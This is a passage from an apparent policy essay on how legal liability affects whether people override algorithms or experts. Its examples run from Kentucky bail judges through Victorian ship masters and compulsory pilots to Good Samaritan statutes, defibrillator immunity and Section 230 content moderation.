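Participants also did not deliberate. Discussion might correct first impressions or magnify them. Suppose twelve jurors each side with the patient at the rates in the double-reading experiment, independently of one another, and every jury eventually adopts its initial majority. The patient would start with a majority in about 94% of juries after a single reading and about 47% after a double reading. That difference of 47 percentage points is more than twice the 22-point difference between individuals.

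*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* distinguishes moral blame from financial responsibility. A participant may think a driver behaved terribly and still want the manufacturer to pay damages, because it has more money or can fix the car. The jury in *Benavides* assigned most of the fault to the driver and still imposed punitive damages on Tesla. The radiology experiments come closer to a verdict than the car experiments because participants had to decide whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, but those participants did not award damages.

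Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, which makes juror attitudes less directly relevant. Those attitudes still matter because lawyers negotiate settlements with a likely verdict in mind.

### Whether expected blame changes decisions

Even a perfect forecast of jury verdicts would not be enough to predict how operators behave, because their decisions depend on *perceived liability* (the consequences they expect) rather than *actual liability* (the consequences that courts, insurers and employers impose). An operator who overestimates the legal risk of overriding may not do it even when the law would have protected them, and a change in the law will not influence anyone who hasn't heard of it.

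In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study about psychiatry, doctors worried about their legal position when their own assessments differed from an AI's recommendation. They may not act on these worries. There is much less evidence of actual liability. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor by September 2026.

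#### Kentucky's bail judges

Some of the best evidence about behaviour comes from judges. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 decisions in Kentucky on whether an arrested person must post money to leave jail. Judges could already see whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, but no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason over the phone, such as "flight risk".

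Release without money bail rose by about 50%, relative to high-risk cases, in the cases where the recommendation applied. The ratings were calculated in the same way before and after the change, so the recommendation told judges who already used them nothing new about the defendant. If judges cared only about information, the recommendation should have had no effect.

The law also required judges to consider the ratings, which they had previously used in about 80% of cases. After accounting for this change, Albright estimated that the recommendation itself increased releases without money bail by 30% to 40% in cases just below the high-risk threshold. Albright also examined people facing minor charges who had no risk factors, for whom the rating would have given judges almost no new information. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points in this group.

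Albright explains the change with a model in which judges weigh the criticism they might face. In the model, a judge requires money bail when

(probability of misconduct after release) × (cost to the judge of that misconduct) > (probability that money bail leads to detention) × (cost to the judge of detention).

Suppose money bail leads to detention half the time, and the judge expects misconduct after release to be five times as bad as detention. The judge will require money bail when the probability of misconduct exceeds 10%. If a recommendation to release halves the criticism that follows a bad outcome, the threshold rises to 20%, and defendants with a probability between 10% and 20% are now released without paying.

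Albright uses the word "liability", but the harm to judges in the model is to their reputation. American judges are immune from damages claims over their rulings, so fear of being sued cannot explain the result. The result is still relevant to operators because it suggests that people override advice less when following it gives them someone else to blame. Albright cites New York judges who said in court that they had released people only because the law forced them to.

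Other explanations also fit. The recommendation came from the legislature, and judges may have followed it because they respected the law or had been told what policy the state wanted. Having to give a reason, even a brief one, may also have discouraged some overrides. Albright's summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis states the conclusion more cautiously, as a change in "the cost of certain decisions", and doesn't mention liability.

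#### Private regret and public scrutiny

A recommendation might influence people even if nobody else would blame them for a mistake. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker who feels worse about a mistake after going against the algorithm. A doctor with these preferences orders a test that the software recommends even after judging that the patient doesn't need it. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that designers could sometimes improve decisions by withholding a recommendation when the algorithm is least certain.

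How responsible people feel also changes with the choices a system gives them. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations. An AI system let them choose from six, four, two or one of the possible actions. Those with only one option felt less responsible if the drone crashed, but they did not assign more responsibility to the AI or its developer. The experiment measured how people felt after a crash and does not show that they chose differently to avoid blame.

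To separate private regret from fear of public blame, researchers need a setting where public scrutiny changes while the algorithm stays the same. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) uses judicial elections. Judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive partisan election, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. The number of defendants who committed misconduct changed little. The timing suggests that public scrutiny caused the shift, though judges facing voters might have detained more high-risk defendants even without an algorithm.

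## Ship captains who had to decide whether to overrule a compulsory pilot

For about a century, English law gave shipowners a financial reason to want their captains not to overrule a compulsory pilot. The owner usually paid nothing for damage the ship did while directed by a pilot the law required it to take, but could have to pay for all the damage that followed if the captain overruled the pilot. Parliament voted to end this arrangement in 1913, after a debate in which supporters and opponents both predicted how captains would respond to liability.

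### The exemption

A maritime pilot is a local expert who boards a ship to direct it through a harbour, river or channel. In a district with compulsory pilotage, most ships had to take one. The pilot decided the course and speed, while the captain, or *master*, remained in command of the ship and its crew. The pilot usually knew the channel better, but the master could step in, so the master's position was like that of the operator of an autonomous system.

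Under section 633 of the *Merchant Shipping Act, 1894*, neither owner nor master was answerable for damage caused by the fault or incapacity of a qualified pilot in charge of the ship where the law required a pilot. Parliament had first passed such an exemption in 1812. The Solicitor General explained the principle in an 1868 parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard. Employers answer for their servants because they choose them and can command them. A shipowner could neither choose a compulsory pilot nor give the pilot orders, so the pilot was not the owner's servant.

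The injured party could sue the pilot, but pilots had little money. Stephen Cave, a minister at the Board of Trade, said in the same debate that Thames bargeowners complained of being "perpetually run down by steamers" and of getting nothing from the pilots. Even if the pilot went to prison, the owner got no money for a barge worth £200 or £300.

### Why interfering could cost the owner money

A confidential Board of Trade memorandum, which reached New Zealand in 1868 and appears in its published *Despatches from the Secretary of State*, explains that judges thought the shipowner's exemption from liability unjust and had narrowed it as far as they could. They made the owner prove that the pilot had caused the accident, and they held the owner liable if the master or crew had contributed in any degree.

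A master who overruled a compulsory pilot put at risk the owner's defence that the pilot alone was to blame. Suppose the pilot meant to pass ahead of a barge, and the master, fearing a collision, ordered the helm the other way and the ship hit the barge. The master was the owner's servant, so if his order was careless, the owner had to pay. Even a sensible order made it harder to prove that the pilot alone was to blame, because two people had been steering. If the master had kept quiet and the pilot had hit the barge, the owner would probably have paid nothing.

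In *The Maria* (1839), Stephen Lushington, the Admiralty judge who decided many of these cases, linked the owners' liability to the question of when a master should interfere with the pilot. He thought it would be "a most dangerous doctrine" to let masters interfere except in extraordinary circumstances, partly because two people giving orders would make accidents more likely, and partly because interference would severely prejudice the owners, whom the law protected from liability for what the pilot did. An American court later quoted his judgment at length in *Homer Ramsdell Transp. Co. v. Compagnie Generale Transatlantique* (1894).

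The size of the incentive depended on whose property was in danger. Suppose a collision would do £2,000 of damage to the owner's ship and £6,000 to another. The chance of a collision is 30% if the pilot carries on and 10% if the master takes over, but after a takeover a court would blame the master. With the pilot in charge, the owner bears only the damage to his own ship, so his expected loss is 30% of £2,000, or £600. If the master takes over, the owner bears the damage to both ships, and his expected loss is 10% of £8,000, or £800. Taking over reduces the total expected damage from £2,400 to £800 but leaves the owner £200 worse off.

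With these invented figures, the owner would gain from a takeover only if it cut the chance of a collision by more than three quarters. The incentive to stand by would be even stronger if a large steamer were bearing down on a barge, since nearly all the damage would be to the barge. It would disappear if the pilot were about to run the ship onto rocks with nobody else nearby. The exemption therefore discouraged interference most when the people at risk were the barge and dock owners who complained about it in Parliament.

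### Speaking up and taking over

Masters had a safe way to object. In *The Lochlibo*, Lushington distinguished between advising a pilot and interfering with one. A master could consult the pilot, say that the present course was wrong or suggest a better one, but calling out an order to the helm counted as interference.

Masters also had a duty to take over in extreme cases. In *The Maria*, Lushington said that a master must watch the pilot and step in if the pilot was plainly incompetent through drink, ignorance or any other cause. In *The Peerless* (1860), he said that the master "ought to interfere" if the pilot was drunk or steering towards certain destruction, but that such occasions were very rare (quoted in Woonings, *The Plot of the Pilot*).

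By 1907 courts expected more of masters who noticed a pilot's less obvious mistakes. In *The Tactician*, Mr Justice Bargrave Deane held that a master could not "fold his arms" and disclaim responsibility because a pilot was in charge. The master had failed to warn the pilot of imminent danger, and the judge found the two equally responsible. Any fault by the master defeated the owner's exemption from liability, so the owner could lose it because the master had done nothing about an obvious danger.

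The difficult cases were those in which the master spoke up and the pilot disagreed. On 10 December 1892, the French steamship *La Bretagne* was backing out of its dock in New York under a compulsory pilot. It began to turn down the Hudson but then stopped turning, probably because the incoming tide caught the bottom of the hull. The master suggested stopping. The pilot thought there was still room and kept going. By the time he ordered the engines into reverse, it was too late to avoid a pier.

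The owner of the pier that the ship hit sued the shipping company in the case that became *Homer Ramsdell*. William Choate, the referee who tried it, relied heavily on the English decisions. He found the pilot negligent for reversing too late, but said that the master had done his full duty by pointing out the danger. Choate reasoned that the pilot was supposed to know the currents better, and that although the master had been right about the danger, the case was not extreme enough to justify a takeover.

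### Why Parliament changed the rule

The main complaint about the exemption was that it left innocent people uncompensated. In 1888 a select committee recommended abolishing it, but the government's pilotage bill the next year left the recommendation out, to the annoyance of wharf and barge operators. In 1911 a departmental committee wrote that it was "difficult to exaggerate the hardships" the rule caused. An international convention agreed at Brussels in 1910 had committed Britain to the principle that a ship should be liable for a collision even when a compulsory pilot was at fault.

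On 5 February 1913, the Commons debated a clause to end shipowners' exemption from liability for a compulsory pilot's mistakes (Hansard 1913). Sir Edwin Cornwall, who moved the clause, talked about the victims. Leslie Scott, who had represented the government at Brussels, said that the owner escaped liability if the pilot made a mistake and the master did not interfere. He argued that the master therefore "necessarily to some degree loses that sense of responsibility" on which good navigation depended. Scott said that many leading shipowners agreed, including the chairman of Cunard.

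This argument was decades old by 1913. The Board of Trade memorandum had warned that ending the liability of the owner and crew seriously weakened the security against mismanagement. In 1887 the lawyer R. G. Marsden had called for owners to be liable if they let a pilot navigate carelessly when they were free to replace the pilot at any moment. The effect on masters was therefore a stated but secondary reason for the reform.

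These critics, however, mostly described a loss of vigilance. They gave no example of a master who saw a collision coming, thought about the owner's exemption and kept quiet. Lushington came closest to describing that calculation, and he thought the owner's interest was a good reason for restraint. It is fair to infer from how the exemption worked that it deterred masters from overriding the pilot, but that goes somewhat further than the reformers did.

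#### What masters actually did

There is little evidence about how masters behaved. The Liverpool MP Samuel Graves told the Commons in 1868 that most masters considered themselves relieved of all responsibility once a pilot came aboard, and that a large share of losses in the Channel happened with a pilot on board. But ships took pilots where navigation was dangerous, so many losses would have happened with a pilot aboard anyway. Masters also had reasons other than liability to leave the ship to the pilot. According to a Victorian magazine article republished by Dickens Journals Online, a master was usually "only too glad, after a long voyage," to hand over the ship.

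The best example of liability changing a decision concerns whether masters qualified as pilots. A master who passed a pilotage examination no longer needed a pilot. If he took one anyway, the pilot was voluntary and the owner was liable for the pilot's mistakes. Board of Trade officials suspected that some masters avoided the examination for this reason. They also recalled the master of a Scottish passenger steamer who had asked them to reduce the area his certificate covered, because his ability to pilot the ship exposed his owner to liability. This master plainly understood the law, but he had time to think, and probably to talk to his employer, unlike a master watching a pilot steer towards a barge.

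#### Opponents who feared too many overrides

The clause's opponents also expected liability to change what masters did, and they disliked this. Watson Rutherford predicted that a master whose owner was liable would take "jolly good care" not to obey any order likely to cause an accident, so the pilot's authority would be "set aside". Richard Holt, a shipowner, thought the master might send the pilot to the saloon and still have to pay the fee. He also objected that owners would pay for the mistakes of someone they could not control.

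They feared that masters who did not know the channel would overrule pilots unnecessarily. The fear was reasonable, because the law required ships to take pilots on the assumption that the pilot usually knew better. Rutherford argued that if owners were to be liable, Parliament should abolish compulsory pilotage.

The Commons accepted the clause, which became section 15 of the *Pilotage Act, 1913*. It made the owner or master of a ship under compulsory pilotage answerable for damage "in the same manner as he would if pilotage were not compulsory". The section was to take effect on 1 January 1918, or earlier if an international agreement required it. The delay gave Britain time to negotiate limits on shipowners' total liability, which the owners wanted in return.

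The change also affected claims brought by shipowners. After the steamship *Tower Field* ran aground at Workington in 1941, its owners and the harbour board sued each other. According to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime case summaries, the Court of Appeal took the view that "answerable" covered a shipowner who was suing in tort as well as one who was being sued. A pilot's carelessness could therefore count against the owner in both cases.

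In the earlier example, the owner would now expect to lose £2,400 (30% of £8,000) if the master left the pilot in charge, and £800 if the master took over. The reform made the owner pay in both cases, which removed the owner's advantage from doing nothing. It gave masters no special protection if they interfered and got it wrong.

Compulsory pilotage survived, so Rutherford and Holt were wrong that the reform would make it pointless. Nobody appears to have studied whether masters overruled pilots more often after 1918, or whether they had fewer collisions. A simple comparison of accidents before and after would be hard to interpret because the war had disrupted shipping.

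### Why American ships were liable anyway

In *The China* (1868), the U.S. Supreme Court described a New York law that also required foreign ships to take a pilot, or at least pay for one. But the Court held the ship liable for a collision that its compulsory pilot had caused. Under maritime law, the collision created a lien, a claim on the ship itself that remained even if the ship changed owners. The lien applied whether or not the pilot was the owner's servant. An owner could therefore lose the ship because of a pilot's mistake, and had much less to gain from a master who did not intervene.

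This liability applied only to the ship itself. In 1901 the Supreme Court held in the *Homer Ramsdell* case that an owner was not personally liable at common law for a compulsory pilot's negligence. The owner of the pier that *La Bretagne* damaged therefore had no claim against the shipping company. It had no lien on the ship either, because admiralty courts at that time had no jurisdiction over damage to a pier, which counted as land. Congress gave them jurisdiction over such damage in 1948.

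Until then, the incentive to overrule a pilot in New York harbour could depend on what the ship was about to hit. If it was another vessel, the owner stood to lose up to the value of their ship whether or not the master interfered. If it was a pier, the owner was in much the same position as an English owner, and might pay only if the master took over.

American and English judges nevertheless gave masters similar instructions about when to intervene. In *The Oregon* (1895), where a steamship had struck an anchored vessel on the Columbia River, the U.S. Supreme Court said that the pilot directed the navigation, but that the master could give advice and could displace a pilot who was drunk or obviously incompetent. Since the two countries had different rules about who paid, comparing how often their masters took over would have been a good test of whether liability mattered, but no such comparison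 seems to exist.

### How a pilot differs from an automated system

Pilotage resembles the modern problem because a supervisor could take over from an expert, but doing so could shift the loss from somebody else to the supervisor's side. Britain's immunity from prosecution for the user-in-charge of an automated car is similar, but it protects the person who decides whether to take over, whereas the pilotage exemption mattered mainly to an owner who was not on board.

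The comparison is also weaker because a pilot is a person, who can be negligent, lose a licence, go to prison or be sued. English law excused the shipowner because another person was legally at fault, and software cannot be legally at fault. Some pilots paid large sums. According to Pilotmag's *Pilotage history part 2*, a Clyde pilot had to pay £1,071 in 1902 after the shipowners went bankrupt, although nobody had found the pilot at fault. Pilots had relied on a £100 limit on their liability, but it turned out to protect only those licensed by Trinity House, the largest English pilotage authority.

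The law could require masters to advise a pilot before giving orders, because the pilot might respond by changing course or explaining why there was no danger. A surgeon supervising a laser that cuts bone cannot warn it that it is off course, and usually has to choose between letting it continue and stopping it. The pilotage cases are therefore little guide to how the law should treat an operator who can object only by overriding the system.

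### Master and pilot today

The owner's liability no longer depends on whether the master interfered. Section 16 of the Pilotage Act 1987 carries the 1913 rule into current British law. i-law's *Compulsory pilotage* discusses an international safety regulation that protects the master's discretion to make decisions needed for safety. Pilots' own liability is limited to very small sums, £1,000 in Britain according to Woonings and 1,000 Canadian dollars in Canada according to Gard's *Pilotage Law*, a marine insurer's guide.

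*Master / Pilot Relationship* (Quick, 2021) defends these low limits. George Quick, who has represented American pilots for many years, argues that ships would end up paying for the pilots' insurance through pilotage fees. The ships' own premiums would probably not fall by as much, so they would pay twice to cover the same risk.

Quick objects to describing the pilot as a mere adviser, as many ships' logs do. In North America, the pilot has the authority to direct the ship, and the master commands the crew that carries out the directions. Quick worries that pilots who see themselves as advisers might go along with a risky plan because the master would bear the responsibility. Pilots are also supposed to resist commercial pressure to hurry, which is difficult if the master can dismiss them at will. A rule that makes it too easy to override pilots could therefore weaken their judgment and add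 to the master's mistakes. Quick has an interest in pilots' independence, but the argument does not depend on it.

The master must still intervene if the pilot is incapacitated, manifestly incompetent, or putting the ship in clear and imminent danger. In North America, a master who displaces a pilot must settle the disagreement or ask for another pilot before continuing. Quick writes that in practice masters raise their concerns early and resolve them with the pilot before the danger becomes imminent.

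## Roadside rescuers and online services: laws that protect those who step in

Parliament dealt with the shipowner's incentive by making the owner pay whether or not the master interfered. American legislatures took the opposite approach with people who help strangers in an emergency, excusing them from liability. The common law doesn't require strangers to help but can hold them liable for a careless rescue, so a doctor who stopped at a crash risked a malpractice suit that he could have avoided by driving past.

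### Doctors at the roadside

In 1959 California passed the first *Good Samaritan statute*, named after the traveller in the Bible who helps an injured stranger. The law protected licensed doctors who gave emergency care in good faith at the scene from having to pay damages for anything they did or failed to do.

The California Court of Appeal explained the reasoning behind the statute in *Colby v. Schwartz* (1978). A doctor at the roadside has little equipment and may be working outside their specialty, so treatment is more likely to fail than in a hospital. Malpractice law already allowed for this by comparing the doctor with other doctors in similar circumstances. But a jury had to make that comparison, so a careful doctor could still face a trial. The statute was meant to discourage patients from suing at all.

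Probably few people had sued their rescuers. The New Jersey Supreme Court, in *Velazquez v. Jiminez* (2002), cited legal scholars who could find no physician in any state sued before 1959 for careless aid at the scene of an emergency. A 1999 article found no appellate cases about roadside care either. LSU Law's *Good Samaritan Laws* notes that no real doctor had lost such a case, though millions of people had watched the television doctor Dr. Kildare lose one. The lawsuits over poor emergency care involved doctors who already had a duty to treat the patient.

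The lack of lawsuits suggests that doctors who stopped faced a much smaller legal risk than the profession believed, although these searches could have missed claims that settled quietly. It doesn't prove that doctors were unafraid, because if most had driven past, there would have been few rescuers to sue.

Other states copied California. New Jersey protected health practitioners in 1963 and everyone else in 1968, and eventually all fifty states had a similar law. By 1987 there were 117 statutes, with different rules about who qualified and where. One legal commentator called them a "legal placebo" because many of the people they covered did not know it or could not tell how far the protection went.

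### Pulled from a crashed car

California had extended its protection to ordinary people by 1980, but the wording left a gap that the state's Supreme Court did not consider until *Van Horn v. Watson* (2008). The case arose from a crash in the early hours after Halloween 2004. A group of friends had left a bar in two cars, and one car hit a kerb and a light pole at about 45 miles an hour. Lisa Torti got out of the other car and removed Alexandra Van Horn from the front passenger seat of the crashed one. Van Horn was left permanently paralysed.

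Torti said she had seen smoke and liquid and feared the car would blow up. She said she lifted Van Horn out with one arm under her legs and the other behind her back, but Van Horn said Torti yanked her out "like a rag doll". Other witnesses saw no smoke, and said Torti put Van Horn down right beside the car. If the car was about to burn, Torti was right to move Van Horn even though doing so may have injured her spine, but otherwise the rescue was unnecessary. Torti had to decide immediately, much like the Waymo driver in Mountain View.

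Van Horn sued her for negligence. The trial judge dismissed the claim under a statute that protected any person who, in good faith and without payment, gave "emergency care at the scene of an emergency". The Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that those words covered only medical care. The legislature had placed the statute in a part of the code about emergency medical services, which defined an emergency as a need for immediate medical attention. The majority was also reluctant to assume that the legislature had meant to abolish most of the common-law rule on careless rescue.

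Justice Marvin Baxter, writing for the other three, thought this reading produced absurd results. Under it, a person who dived in to save a drowning swimmer could be sued for an injury caused on the way to shore, but not for one caused while trying to revive the swimmer on the beach. Yet all seven justices agreed that the trial judge should not have dismissed the case. Baxter's group wanted a trial on whether Torti had reasonably believed there was an emergency. Van Horn's claim could proceed, but no justice found that Torti had been careless.

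Five days later, a member of the state assembly introduced a bill to change the law. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Bill Analysis* (2009) lists support from both the Consumer Attorneys of California and the Civil Justice Association of California, and no registered opposition. The Civil Justice Association argued that the ruling was already making people less willing to help. Its evidence was a statement from a state commission advising non-profit organisations to consult their lawyers about volunteers. The statement shows that administrators were worried, but it doesn't document any bystander declining to help.

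The California Legislature passed the amendment as *Torts* (2009), and it took effect that August. It protects ordinary people who give medical or nonmedical help without payment, unless they act with gross negligence or wilful or wanton misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2009) cites court decisions that describe gross negligence as a failure to take even slight care, or as behaviour far below what is normally expected. Someone who hurts a friend's back while pulling them from a smoking car would rarely meet that description.

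The change also removed immunity from passers-by who gave first aid in good faith but with extreme carelessness, because it added an exception for gross negligence that the old statute lacked. It did not help Torti, because it applied only to lawsuits filed after it took effect.

California's compromise was common. By the Assembly committee's count, about seven states gave rescuers complete immunity and at least 40 gave partial immunity. A few, including Vermont and Rhode Island, also required people to help when they could do so safely, which removed some of the legal advantage of not helping.

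### A machine that decides whether to shock

An *automated external defibrillator* is a portable device that can restart a heart with an electric shock. Its software analyses the patient's heart rhythm, and the user can give a shock only if the software decides one is needed. The device lets untrained people do what once took a clinician, but someone still has to fetch it and use it quickly. The House Committee on Commerce's *Cardiac Arrest Survival Act of 2000* (2000) reports that a patient's chance of survival falls by 10% for each minute of delay.

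The lawyer Richard Lazar told the committee that people were not buying or using defibrillators because they expected to be sued. He added that court records did not really justify this fear, but that "perception is reality". Congress responded with a federal immunity, codified as *Liability regarding emergency use of automated external defibrillators* (2000). It protects anyone who uses or tries to use a defibrillator in what a reasonable person would take for a life-threatening heart emergency, even if there turns out to be no such emergency. It also protects whoever bought the device, unless the harm resulted from their failure to maintain it, tell the local emergency services where it was, or train the employees likely to use it. People can still be sued for gross negligence or recklessness. The federal rule applies only where state law does not already protect the same class of people.

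The federal statute defines a defibrillator as a device that can determine without the user whether to give a shock. If the device also has a manual mode, it must be set to automatic. A rescuer who distrusted the software and switched to manual would therefore lose the federal immunity, although a state statute might still protect them. The federal immunity encourages people to use a defibrillator but not to override it. This makes sense for passers-by, who are unlikely to read a heart rhythm better than the software does, but it would be a poor model for operators whose job is to notice when the software is wrong.

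### Whether immunity led to more rescues

Good evidence that these laws increased rescues is hard to find. A 2025 review, *Influencing factors of public willingness to implement cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, credits Good Samaritan laws with making people more willing to perform CPR. But all the studies it reviewed relied on questionnaires designed by their own researchers, and what people say they would do may differ from what they do when a stranger collapses.

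Such surveys do find that people worry about the law. In *Public Knowledge and Attitudes towards Bystander Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation in China*, 98.7% of laypeople said they would perform CPR on a family member and 76.3% on a stranger. When asked what made them hesitate to help strangers, 53.2% named legal problems and 44.4% a lack of knowledge. Legal immunity might reassure the first group, but the second needs training. People also care more about their relatives, which must explain some of the gap.

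Evidence on defibrillators gives little more support. More than a decade after the federal Act, the Sudden Cardiac Arrest Foundation's *Cardiac Arrest Survival Act of 2011 Would Provide Broad Good Samaritan Protection* reported that bystanders used a defibrillator on only 2% of people whose hearts stopped outside hospital. The foundation partly blamed continuing fear of liability and wanted broader immunity. Differences between state laws could be part of the explanation. *A Summary of Public Access Defibrillation Laws, United States, 2010* identified three states that gave untrained rescuers no immunity. But bystanders also need a defibrillator nearby. In Las Vegas casinos, survival rose from under 10% to 57% after the casinos installed devices and trained staff, according to testimony Congress heard before it passed the Act. The casinos did this before they had federal immunity, though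 Nevada law may have reassured them.

Fear of liability may matter less to rescuers than lawmakers have assumed. The legal scholar David Hyman studied American rescues and told the University of Illinois News Bureau that people were "amazingly willing" to take risks for others. By his count, about 100 Americans die each year trying to save someone, six times the number who died over a decade because nobody tried to rescue them. Hyman thought people needed better training in when not to attempt a rescue. His figures can't isolate the effect of legal immunity, and failures to rescue are harder to count than rescuers' deaths because nobody records the drivers who pass without stopping.

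### Why people on duty are left out

Good Samaritan laws usually exclude anyone who already had a duty to help. In *Colby*, two surgeons on a hospital's emergency call panel claimed immunity under the 1959 statute and a later companion section after their patient, who had been in a car accident, died during an operation. The court refused, reasoning that hospital patients already receive care and that surgeons doing their normal work do not need a special inducement to treat them. Excusing their negligence could lower the quality of care and would leave many more injured patients without a remedy.

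Other laws also withhold protection from people who step in as part of their job. California nurses are immune only for emergency care given outside both the place and the course of their employment, according to the California Board of Registered Nursing's *Good Samaritan* (1994). The federal defibrillator immunity excludes health professionals using the device as part of their job. Similar rules would exclude most operators of autonomous systems, since safety drivers and control-room workers are paid to step in.

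The line is less clear when someone at work helps with a problem that is not theirs. In *Velazquez*, an obstetrician could not complete a delivery because the baby's shoulders were stuck, and called for help. Angela Ranzini, a specialist with no previous connection to the patient, tried to deliver the baby, then helped prepare for an emergency Caesarean. The baby was born with severe brain damage and died before age three. The other defendants settled, and a jury assigned Ranzini 3% of the liability.

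Ranzini argued that doctors would let patients suffer if the law did not protect those who answered a colleague's call. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to attribute such conduct to the medical profession, and said that doctors' contracts, hospital rules and ethics made it unlikely. It held that the state's statute did not apply inside a hospital, where staff and equipment were available. Two justices dissented. California's courts have been more generous. In *Burciaga v. St. John's Hospital* (1986), the California Court of Appeal protected a doctor who gave emergency care in a hospital, within his own specialty, to a patient he had no duty to treat. The law firm Severson & Werson describes a later ruling that protected a Costco employee who intervened in a fist fight between customers at the company's petrol station.

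The 3% share assigned to Ranzini is one of the few figures from a real jury for someone who took over when another person was already in trouble. It suggests that jurors can distinguish a late helper from the people who were there at the start. But the experts disagreed about whether she had done anything wrong, and a small share of a large award can still be a lot of money. She also went through a trial and two appeals.

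Courts exclude people on duty from this protection because they assume the duty is incentive enough. That is true if people would pay at least as much for failing to act as for trying and failing. But an operator who expects to bear a much larger share of the loss after a takeover than after doing nothing has a financial reason to hesitate, despite the duty.

Giving operators of autonomous systems the immunity that rescuers have could encourage them to take over unnecessarily. A passer-by is not liable for doing nothing, so immunity only makes helping as legally safe as not helping. An operator can already be liable for doing nothing, so immunity that covered only takeovers would always make taking over the legally safer choice, even when the system was working well. Proposals to extend rescuers' immunity to operators of AI systems need to account for this difference.

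### Companies that try to help

Businesses can face the same incentive when they take precautions that the law does not require. In a federal Third Circuit appeal, a guest's wife had sued a hotel over emergency care there. A hotel need only call for help and provide basic first aid until help arrives, and this one had called an ambulance at once. But it also kept an oxygen tank and a defibrillator, and she argued that it had a duty to keep such equipment in working order. The court held that even if providing the equipment had increased the hotel's duty, the Good Samaritan Act protected the hotel. Without that protection, a hotel might have reduced its legal risk by not buying the equipment.

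In the 1990s, online services faced this problem on a much larger scale. Under American defamation law, a newspaper is a *publisher* and can be liable for a false statement in a letter it prints, while a bookshop is a *distributor* and is liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the statement.

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York had to decide which of these an online service was. CompuServe gave its subscribers access to Rumorville USA, a daily newsletter about journalism that an outside company wrote and uploaded. The developers of a rival newsletter said that Rumorville had defamed them. CompuServe had no opportunity to review Rumorville before subscribers could read it. The court compared the service to a library and treated it as a distributor. CompuServe won without a trial because there was no evidence that it knew or should have known about the statements.

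Prodigy, a competitor, ran its bulletin boards differently. It advertised itself as a service for families, issued content guidelines, used software to screen out offensive words, and appointed board leaders who could delete messages. In October 1994 an anonymous user wrote on its "Money Talk" board that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president had committed fraud. The firm sued, and in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) a New York trial judge held that Prodigy was a publisher because it had chosen to control what appeared on its boards.

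Suppose six of the roughly 60,000 messages that Prodigy's users posted each day were defamatory, and its moderators would catch four. If Prodigy didn't moderate, all six would stay up, but as a distributor it would probably be liable for none of them. If it moderated, only two would stay up, but as a publisher it could be liable for both, so removing two-thirds of the defamatory messages would make the company worse off.

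The judge had considered this objection and thought that customers might pay more for a moderated service, which would compensate the company for the extra risk. This is possible, and Prodigy had plainly seen a market for family-friendly boards. But the extra revenue would have to exceed the cost of both the moderators and the lawsuits. The ruling came from a single trial judge, and the parties settled before any appeal, so other courts did not have to follow it.

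### Section 230

Within a year, Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden had proposed. It became law in February 1996 under the heading "Protection for 'Good Samaritan' blocking and screening of offensive material". The accompanying congressional report named *Stratton Oakmont* as a decision the section was meant to overrule.

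Section 230 protects online services in two main ways. It bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It also protects a service that removes material in good faith because it considers the material obscene, harassing or otherwise objectionable. Prodigy could now delete four of the six defamatory messages without becoming liable for the two it missed.

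But the first protection applies whether or not the service moderates anything. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user had advertised T-shirts with jokes about the Oklahoma City bombing shortly after the attack, and had given Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisements, received many abusive calls and death threats. He complained to America Online and later sued, saying that it had been too slow to remove the messages and had failed to stop new ones. Under the old law, a distributor that knew about a defamatory statement could have been liable, but the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held that section 230 barred this kind of claim as well.

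The court argued that liability based on knowledge would discourage moderation. A service that investigated complaints or screened its own boards would learn about more harmful messages, and each discovery could become evidence against it, so it would be safer not to look. Services might also delete anything that attracted a complaint, since checking every one would be expensive. This is a serious argument for broad immunity, but the immunity left Zeran with no claim against the only company that could have removed the messages.

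Judge Frank Easterbrook put the objection in economic terms in *Doe v. GTE* (2003), a case about a company that hosted websites selling secretly filmed videos of college athletes undressing. He reasoned that moderation costs money and may drive away paying customers, so a service that is immune whether or not it moderates may choose the "do-nothing option". He thought that would be an odd result for a law with "Good Samaritan" in its heading, but his court decided the case on other grounds.

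For most claims about what users post, section 230 removes the operator's liability both for stepping in and for doing nothing, so the operator has no legal reason to step in. Removing the penalty for intervening may be enough for a driver, who can brake easily and does not want to hit anyone. A company that has to hire thousands of moderators needs some other motive, such as keeping advertisers. Many large services moderate heavily, but Prodigy did so before section 230 existed, so the practice alone does not show what the immunity achieved.

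The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes have proposed protecting only services that take reasonable steps against unlawful uses they know about. A service that ignored repeated complaints like Zeran's could then lose its immunity. But courts would have to decide what was reasonable, and a small service might not be able to afford to prove in court that its moderation was good enough.

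Congress narrowed the immunity in 2018 by allowing certain claims over sex trafficking. Craigslist, the classified advertising site, closed its personal ads section within days of the vote. It said it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Craigslist could stop carrying the ads, so it did not have to choose between moderating them and leaving them alone.

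## Pilots who overrode the autopilot or a collision warning

Courts were deciding who is legally responsible for an autopilot long before anyone built a self-driving car. Unlike most other operators, pilots are aboard and may die if they make the wrong decision, so their fear of a lawsuit competes with a much stronger fear of death. But many violent upsets and near misses injure passengers and leave the crew unhurt, and prosecutors can charge a crew that survives.

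### Responsibility stayed in the cockpit

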